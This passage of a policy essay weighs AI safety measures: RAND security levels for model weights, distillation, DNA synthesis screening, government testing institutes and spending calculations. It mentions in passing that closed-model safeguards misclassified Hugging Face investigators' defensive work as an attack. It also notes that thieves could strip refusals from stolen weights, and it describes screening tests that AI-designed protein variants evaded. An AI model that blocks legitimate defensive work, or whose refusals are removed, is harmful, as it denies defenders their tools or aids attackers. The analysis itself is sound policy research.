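RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power. RAND therefore defines level 5 cautiously, as a system that could plausibly claim to stop most such operations.

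### What level 5 would cost

RAND's framework doesn't include a cost estimate for level 5. In a later proposal for a national programme, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the framework's lead author, Nevo, roughly estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and run them jointly with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. He wants the programme to take two to three years.

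Time may be a bigger problem than money. RAND said in 2024 that level 5 wasn't yet achievable and that some of the work could take years. The SL5 Task Force, a group of AI companies, data centre operators and others trying to make level 5 practical, doubts that the level will be ready soon enough. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies on the default path will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches level 5.

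The effect on research speed is the hardest drawback to estimate. RAND says that level 4 already reduces productivity and convenience much more than level 3 does. Some of its experts wanted only a few dozen people at each company to have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that many people tend to have access because preparing data and training a large model takes many teams. RAND suggests giving most of them an interface that lets them work with the model but not copy it. That would reduce the conflict between security and productivity, though probably not remove it.

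Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, expects real economic costs as well as slower progress, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a level 5 standard meant to keep researchers productive. It will be unclear whether the standard succeeds until somebody builds a data centre that follows it.

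### Where the companies stand

In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most frontier companies were finishing security level 2 and moving into level 3, and that the most advanced might have begun some of level 4. The companies' commitments at the time were mostly modest. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only level 2 security for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for promising no specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

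Anthropic's promises were more detailed. The security standard it first applied in May 2025 covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Its most important exclusion, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is for states that devise new attacks. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic didn't think any leading developer had sufficient protections against these attackers.

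In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people for the rating, and Reuters couldn't verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Rosen told the Financial Times on the record that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

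If the 2025 guess and the 2026 rating are both right, the companies made little progress in a year and a half toward stopping states from stealing their models, while such theft became much more dangerous. But RAND says it is difficult and even controversial to decide whether a real system meets a given security level, so two assessors could easily rate the same company differently. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than either estimate, since a company has little reason to understate its own security.

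### What governments have asked for

The American government has mostly contributed advice so far. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop in July 2026, and its agenda includes talks on a level 5 standard and on a RAND standard for level 3 (NIST, 2026). NIST has also drafted a guideline on securing AI data centres. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft covers insider threats and the extra exposure from training one model across several sites.

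Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training so that they can recover from a failure, and a thief could steal any of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards don't protect these copies well enough. It also notes that a company has to weigh containing an intrusion against the computing time it would lose by interrupting work.

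California's transparency law makes large developers describe how they secure their weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Nevo gives two reasons why they won't do enough voluntarily. A company bears only part of the damage from a theft that harms the whole country, and it may fall behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors don't. A rule for all American developers would largely solve the second problem among them. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, which companies can't buy.

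### Leaks, thefts and distillation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

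The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. RAND says most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew about never became public. Attackers have also broken into other systems at leading companies, including Microsoft's email.

Copying by *distillation* is much better documented. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the same abilities. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six AI companies based in China had done this on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the companies used outputs from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

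Distillation requires only a model's answers, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it. Companies can limit each customer's queries and look for suspicious patterns, but limiting queries conflicts with selling access to the model. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how well such countermeasures work.

Research methods are even harder to protect than model weights, because a researcher can reveal one in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend RAND's security levels to cover research methods, note that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At the highest levels, protecting methods could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to. The benefits would still be uncertain, because a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it.

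### What protection buys when rivals are months behind

Stealing a model may hardly be worth the trouble if everyone will soon be able to download a similar one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K3, claims the model beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

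On those figures, a thief who takes a model on the day of its release gains roughly four to seven months, and one who takes it three months later gains one to four. That is far less than the years of advantage that *AI Security Priorities* warns could be lost. However, thieves can also take unreleased models, and stealing one three months before its release raises the gain to between seven and ten months. A spy who can steal every new model doesn't fall behind at all.

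A few months of protection can still matter if the stolen model is dangerous enough. OpenAI staged the release of Astra's advanced cyber abilities to give defenders time to repair vulnerable software before attackers had an equally good tool. Someone who had stolen Astra's weights could have removed its refusals and started attacking immediately. For cyberattacks, even four months of protection has considerable value, provided defenders use the time.

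The argument for delay fits other dangers less well. American officials disclosed in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, though they said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Delay gives organisations some time to change their encryption, but it does less to protect messages that adversaries have already collected, unless the contents stop being sensitive before they can be decrypted. With biological weapons, a few months might be enough to tighten controls on materials but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Once a comparable open model exists, security at the original company no longer limits access to the dangerous ability.

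The same figures can be used to estimate how long a company can pause without losing its lead. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 fit within a four-month lead if nobody steals the model, but a year-long pause would exceed it however good the security was.

Security up to about level 3 is worth having under almost any estimate of the risk. Even if the optimists are right, it protects expensive property from criminals and disloyal employees, and many companies already have much of this security in place. Level 5 is harder to justify without some view of the risk, because tens of billions of dollars and slower research would be a lot to give up for a few months' exclusive use of a fairly harmless product.

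Nevo's proposal is meant to avoid that bet. The government would develop the tools for level 5 now and decide later whether companies must use them. It would begin with small facilities that can run models but not train them, which could also serve as emergency storage for a finished model that turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous. This is a sensible conditional rule, since building the facility would take much longer than stealing the model. It would still be low-regret at best, because the preparations cost money even if nobody ever needs them.

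### Brittleness, secrecy and concentrated power

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a society that relies on keeping AI in few hands becomes vulnerable if model weights leak, because it may have neglected defences that would limit the damage, such as controls on dangerous biological materials. They also think AI tends to help people who find and repair software flaws more than those who exploit them, so restricting access could weaken software security.

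The Hugging Face incident gives this some support. The company's investigators turned to open models after the safeguards on closed models misclassified their work as an attack. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use.

But this is mainly an argument against banning open models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies securing the weights they choose not to publish, although their list of no-regret policies doesn't include weight security. A government can require level 3 and also pay for better defences outside the laboratory. The objection is stronger against level 5, which would compete with those defences for money and might lead officials to think they had contained the danger.

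Some pessimists also have doubts about tight security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that current security is far too weak to stop a state from stealing model weights, and predicts that such theft would make international coordination harder. But it also raises the possibility that tight security could do harm by limiting what other countries can see. A government that can't tell what its rival is building may assume the worst and speed up its own work, and an agreement to slow down would need some way for each country to check on the other.

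Secrecy would also make domestic oversight harder. In their joint essay, the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor warned against very rapid AI progress in secret, which a sealed, government-owned data centre could easily hide. Only vetted people could enter Nevo's facilities. Unless those people included independent auditors, and staff could still report what they saw, a few officials and executives would control the most capable models with almost no one able to oversee them.

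## Tests of screening for synthetic DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA defends against biological weapons by controlling the materials, so it can work whether a buyer learned what to order from a stolen AI model, a public chatbot or a textbook.

### How suppliers make and check DNA

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA sends its sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule from chemicals. In many parts of the world, short pieces arrive within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report from EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium. Laboratories can also buy *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA on site.

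A supplier that screens orders uses software to compare each sequence with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is. If either check raises a doubt, an employee looks into the order and may ask for evidence that the work is legitimate, such as biosafety approval.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of synthetic DNA orders to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. The early steps that followed were all voluntary. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, an industry body called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced its own measures in 2009, and the US government published recommendations in 2010.

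People who doubt AI risk can still support screening, as long as they believe somebody might misuse synthetic DNA. Accelerationists have little reason to object, since screening doesn't delay any model's release, and security hawks can treat it as ordinary defence against terrorists. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a law that makes screening mandatory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. That paper is from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter.

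### How much AI helps novices

Screening matters more if AI greatly increases the number of people who could do something dangerous with the DNA, and written tests suggest it might. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Results like these influenced the developers' decisions to add safeguards.

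Laboratory evidence is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from a known sequence. In one group, 76 people could use only ordinary internet resources, while the other 77 could also use leading AI models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the classifiers can't explain the result.

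The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the group without AI (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its 95% confidence interval ranges from AI users being about a quarter as likely to finish as the others to 2.6 times as likely. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from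 0.74 to 2.62.

The age of the models is another limit. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. When they excluded participants who had started one hands-on step with a faulty plan, the success rate at that step could have been as high as 41%. Lack of manual skill may therefore have been less of an obstacle than the original result suggested. A trial with newer models could find a larger effect, but better answers to written questions don't guarantee one.

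Optimists and pessimists can both support screening without first settling how much AI helps. The best experiment so far found no significant help from AI on its main measure, as optimists can fairly point out. Pessimists can reply that the experiment was too small to rule out a doubling and tested models that are now more than a year old.

### How well screening has worked

In the first large test of screening, Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic from 38 suppliers. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of them shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry consortium. Only one company recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. A digest from UNMC, an American medical university, says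 the researchers also obtained genetic material for the toxin ricin. Esvelt wrote in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that this was surprisingly easy, even with companies that check for hazardous sequences.

The exercise shows how suppliers handled orders in October 2023, before the US government tied research money to screening. Because the researchers designed the orders to expose weaknesses, the result of 36 out of 38 doesn't measure the share of all dangerous orders that gets through. But a capable attacker would also look for weaknesses, so the exercise is closer to the case that worries pessimists than a test with undisguised orders would be.

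AI can also design new versions of dangerous proteins that screening software may not recognise. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025). They used AI to create over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of the variants passed the screening.

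The team then worked with the software's developers to update it. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the variants judged most dangerous, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. That figure leaves out the other variants, so it can't be compared directly with the thousands that escaped detection earlier. Nobody made the proteins, and many of the variants might not work.

Even so, the result is encouraging, because the researchers found a gap that AI had opened and the developers reduced it before anyone was known to have exploited it. LeCun expects countermeasures to develop this way. The test was limited, though, because the variants all resembled proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which entirely new proteins might do harm would be a significant challenge.

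Testers of screening software, unlike testers of AI models, have examples they already know to be dangerous, but they still need to agree on which ones to use. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes work on a common set and notes that the breadth of biological risks makes accuracy hard to assess. Software is only one part of the screening process. EBRC planned trials in 2024 and 2025 for its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* that would vary both the customer and the sequence. Such trials also show what employees do after an alert.

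The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also sets a target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. In Esvelt's exercise, about 5% of suppliers didn't ship the fragments.

### What it costs

Most of the comparison with the sequence list is automatic, but near matches are expensive to resolve. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that a highly paid employee then has to work out what the sequence is, who ordered it and whether they are allowed to have it. This cost stays roughly fixed while the price of DNA keeps falling. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, expects screening to make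 up a growing share of the total cost.

False alarms can make screening expensive, as an invented example shows. Suppose harmless orders set off an alarm 1% of the time, and each alarm takes an employee an hour to review, at $100 an hour. Reviews then add an average of $1 to each order, or 0.5% of the price of a $200 order. If the price falls to $20, that $1 is 5% of the price, and if the false-alarm rate also rises to 5%, reviews cost $5 per order, a quarter of the price. A false alarm also delays DNA that the customer could otherwise have had the next day.

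Screening also costs small suppliers more per order. If software and record-keeping cost $50,000 a year, a company with a million orders a year pays five cents per order, while a company with a thousand pays $50. A voluntary system makes this worse because a competitor can skip screening and charge less. In 2019, Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that follow the screening guidelines, so that screening would become a commercial advantage.

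Benchtop machines shift some of the burden of screening to manufacturers and laboratories. A new machine can check with a screening service before it makes any DNA, but many older machines are already in use. The American policy of November 2026 encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for older machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in Science.

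Screening is low-regret for most optimists, provided that false alarms stay rare, and it is clearly cheaper than level 5 security for model weights.

### What the law requires

In April 2024, the White House required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed the new screening framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* says suppliers' duties began on April 26, 2025.

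Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required federal agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page. His administration's AI Action Plan that year still called screening a critical safeguard, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* points out. But the replacement didn't come out until November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline.

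The new policy is stricter than the old one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security nonprofit, sets out what changes:

- Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will test suppliers and software with simulated attacks, where the 2024 framework had relied on companies to vouch for themselves.
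- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

These duties take full effect in October 2027 and bind only recipients of federal life sciences funding and the suppliers that want to sell to them. As of late 2026, no American law requires a supplier to screen an order from a private laboratory. Many suppliers may screen everyone because they serve both kinds of customer, but a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

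Bills in Congress would close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term.

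Screening rules are also unsettled outside the United States. The United Kingdom has relied on guidance, and the European Union's rules are still a proposal. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to American customers.

### Why it has taken so long

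Twenty-four years passed between the synthesis of poliovirus and a US policy with independent checks and penalties. For some of that time, people who took the danger seriously opposed regulation. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that formal rules take too long to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly, and recommended voluntary guidelines. Esvelt's results make voluntary screening hard to defend now, though the recommendation was reasonable when the industry was young.

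Hopkins attributes the recent delay to gridlock in Congress, where a bill can have support from both parties and still never get a vote. Opposition from industry doesn't explain it, because large American suppliers want a law that covers their competitors. Presidents can act faster through funding rules, but their successors can undo them. In July 2025, while the replacement for the 2024 framework was pending, *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that such "policy whiplash" could weaken the market's incentive to adopt screening. A supplier that spent money to meet the 2024 framework had to wait eighteen months to learn what would replace it.

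Epstein and colleagues describe American screening policy as a series of reactive steps. No attack with synthetic DNA has forced Congress to act, and lawmakers can easily put off a measure that most people mildly favour when something else is more urgent. Although low-regret measures have few opponents, they are generally easy to neglect in this way because few politicians would lose an election over it.

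Screening also can't block every route to a biological weapon. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. The present policy gives NIST a year to write the standards, verify the software and test the suppliers, but it makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding".

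## Government testing institutes and public research funding

NIST, which must verify DNA screening with whatever funding Congress provides, also houses the US government's main AI testing team. The team has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Both teams test leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but neither can require a company to hand over a model or block its release.

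### Staff, budgets and access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. It reports annual funding of £66 million and a technical staff of more than 100. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. British law doesn't require developers to cooperate with the institute, but several let it test their models before release.

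The American team began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed again in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) follows the same change at NASA. NIST describes the center's duties under its new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, checking foreign systems for backdoors, and helping industry write voluntary standards.

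In April 2026, the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the centre since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that added a second route, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes in detail:

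1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build a classified set of tests for cyber ability and choose a threshold.
2. A developer may submit a model for evaluation.
3. If the NSA's director decides that the model meets the threshold, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

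All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out licensing or compulsory approval. The White House finalised the details in August but hadn't published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Why each camp wants a state that can test

Pessimists want testers who don't lose money when a model fails, and officials who can judge a company's warning for themselves and act on it while evidence can still help. Optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor also want technical expertise in government. They can hope that a good test will show a particular fear to be exaggerated, which would weaken the case for drastic rules.

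Security hawks have a further reason to support CAISI, since they want to know what Chinese models can do and whether they contain hidden weaknesses. It has evaluated models from DeepSeek and, more recently, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Someone who is not worried about AI catastrophe could support the centre for this work alone.

Accelerationists are the hardest to persuade because testing can delay a release. The White House cancelled plans to sign the AI safety order in May after Trump worried that American companies would lose their lead over China. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. The cut to 30 days and the clause ruling out licences show roughly what it took to get accelerationists to agree.

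### What the tests have found

AISI tests whether models can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network without help. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a version saved later in the model's development had succeeded in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The more important result is that any model finished, because none had before.

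When an attack has many steps, the completion rate can also understate how close a model is to succeeding. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and success at one doesn't affect the others. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish only about 3% of its attempts, so ten attempts will usually show no successes. If it gets each step right 96.3% of the time, it will finish 30% of its attempts, and at 98.4% it will finish 60%. A government that counted only completed attacks would therefore get little warning, which is a reason to record partial progress and set thresholds with a buffer.

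AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need for them. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the estimated growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. If the newer estimate is right, test results go out of date much sooner, and so do laws that name a particular level of ability.

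These results measure what a model can do under test conditions, not how it would fare against a real company whose staff noticed the intrusion and responded. Optimists who think deployment and defences matter most can accept all of the results without expecting a wave of successful attacks.

It is hard to name a decision that the results changed. Anthropic itself chose to limit the release of Mythos Preview in April. According to Prairie Public, that announcement alarmed officials in Washington and helped reverse the administration's policy. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic expanded access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, although AISI had found the newer version at least as capable as the earlier one. The expansion may have been sensible, since it also gave more defenders a head start.

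AISI's tests gave officials independent confirmation of a company's claims about its own product. Companies can also fix weaknesses that government testers find without announcing the fixes, so the public record may understate the tests' effect. CAISI's influence is even harder to judge while it isn't publishing. The only consequence the executive order attaches to a test result is early access for the government, and the order doesn't require any safeguard.

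### Public research money and company spending

Governments also pay for research on alignment, evaluation methods, and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that NIST received $10 million for CAISI for 2026 and $45 million for other AI research, including work on evaluating models. Congress provided this money after rejecting a proposal to cut NIST's budget by 43%.

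Britain's AISI runs the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told Greenberg, a reporter for the news site Digit, that progress on alignment wasn't keeping up with AI development. AISI also has a £5 million Challenge Fund, which covers human oversight of autonomous systems and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The European Commission set aside about €9 million in 2025 for outside help with assessing dangerous capabilities under the EU's AI Act.

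These sums are small compared with general public support for AI. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030. AISI's budget over four years would be about a sixth of that.

Public budgets for AI testing and research are tiny compared with private AI investment. In slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts AI investment at about 1% of American GDP. That is roughly $290 billion, more than 5,000 times NIST's $55 million. Companies also fund safety research, so the gap between all safety research and all AI investment is smaller. But companies don't have to publish what they learn, and outside researchers need other funding to check it.

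### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large these budgets should be. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of dying, one death is expected, so removing the risk is worth $10 million, or $100,000 per person. Removing a 0.01% risk is worth $1,000 per person.

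Removing a 1% risk would be worth more than a year of American GDP, which is about $85,000 a person. Jones suggests that if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spending 5–10% of GDP each year could be appropriate. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount.

The calculation counts only people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue similarly that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing much more to prevent catastrophes in general. A government can therefore take the argument seriously without holding a controversial view about the value of future generations.

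The figures of $100,000 and $1,000 are what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. If research removes only part of it, the value falls in proportion:

| Risk of death | Value if research removes all of it | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $1 |

NIST's $55 million is about 16 cents per American, less than any figure in the table. Even someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should support that budget if it removes more than about one six-thousandth of the risk. At that estimate, spending 5% of GDP, or $4,250 per person every year, would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk, because a single year's cost would exceed the benefit.

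Jones builds effectiveness into a model. He writes the risk that remains after spending as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes that share. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or the spending ineffective.

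Jones's baseline recommendation of 15.8% of GDP looks far too high on his own figures. Ten years of spending at that level would cost about $134,000 a person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. His March 2025 equations seem to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtract only one year of its cost. With all ten years of costs included, the best level of spending in the baseline would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above roughly 2.4%.

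A small research budget may still be worthwhile. Jones's assumption about effectiveness applies to a programme as large as the economy, which would run out of good projects and trained researchers long before it ran out of money. The first $55 million should achieve much more per dollar, though nobody has measured how much. A commenter on the online essay *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) asks for this number, the reduction in risk per dollar.

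Some larger estimates avoid the problem by assuming that the spending works. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid a risk of about 1%, but its comparison assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome. The paper also uses 1% to represent LeCun's view, although Field's list puts LeCun's estimate at effectively zero.

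### Asteroids and the value of a life

Governments may not value preventing extinction as highly as Jones assumes. Chevalier (2025) tests this in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, using US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion for a 1.2 in 100,000 reduction in the ten-year risk of an asteroid devastating the country. That implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for the same ten-year horizon.

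If a life is valued at $0.75 million, the smallest figure in the table falls from $1 to less than 8 cents, and NIST's 16 cents would no longer be worth paying for someone with those beliefs. But low spending in the past doesn't show that it was wise. Chevalier herself finds it hard to dispute Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. She suggests that the public may find very small probabilities difficult to judge.

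She also points out that one country's safety research protects everybody, so each government is tempted to let others pay. Joint funds such as the Alignment Project reduce this problem a little.

### Dependence on voluntary access

Government testers can examine only what companies let them see. Companies can also limit the access of the private evaluation firms that Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting, or end the arrangement. A company that expects its model to do well has every reason to cooperate, but one that is worried about the result could offer a short test of a weaker version.

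So far, the leading American developers have signed agreements anyway, and refusing to renew one would attract attention. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release. In the EU, the AI Act already gives the European Commission the power, on paper, to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and to fine a developer that refuses.

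A law could make testing compulsory without requiring a licence. A company would have to submit its model for 30 days but could release it afterwards, whatever the result. Many optimists would prefer this to an approval system, but a pessimist would ask what happens when the model fails. If open models are about four months behind, the 30 days would also use up a quarter of the company's lead, unless testing runs alongside work the company would be doing anyway.

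### Who controls the testers

Companies might come to control the institutes that test them. CAISI's official role includes being industry's main contact with the government, and AISI recruits from the companies whose models it tests. The Decoder notes that compulsory government testing would favour large, well-funded developers and could shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. OpenAI may sincerely want compulsory testing and also profit from it.

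A testing institute would be hard to staff without people from industry, because much of the expertise is there. Publishing methods and results would let outsiders check the work, so CAISI's silence on both is a loss.

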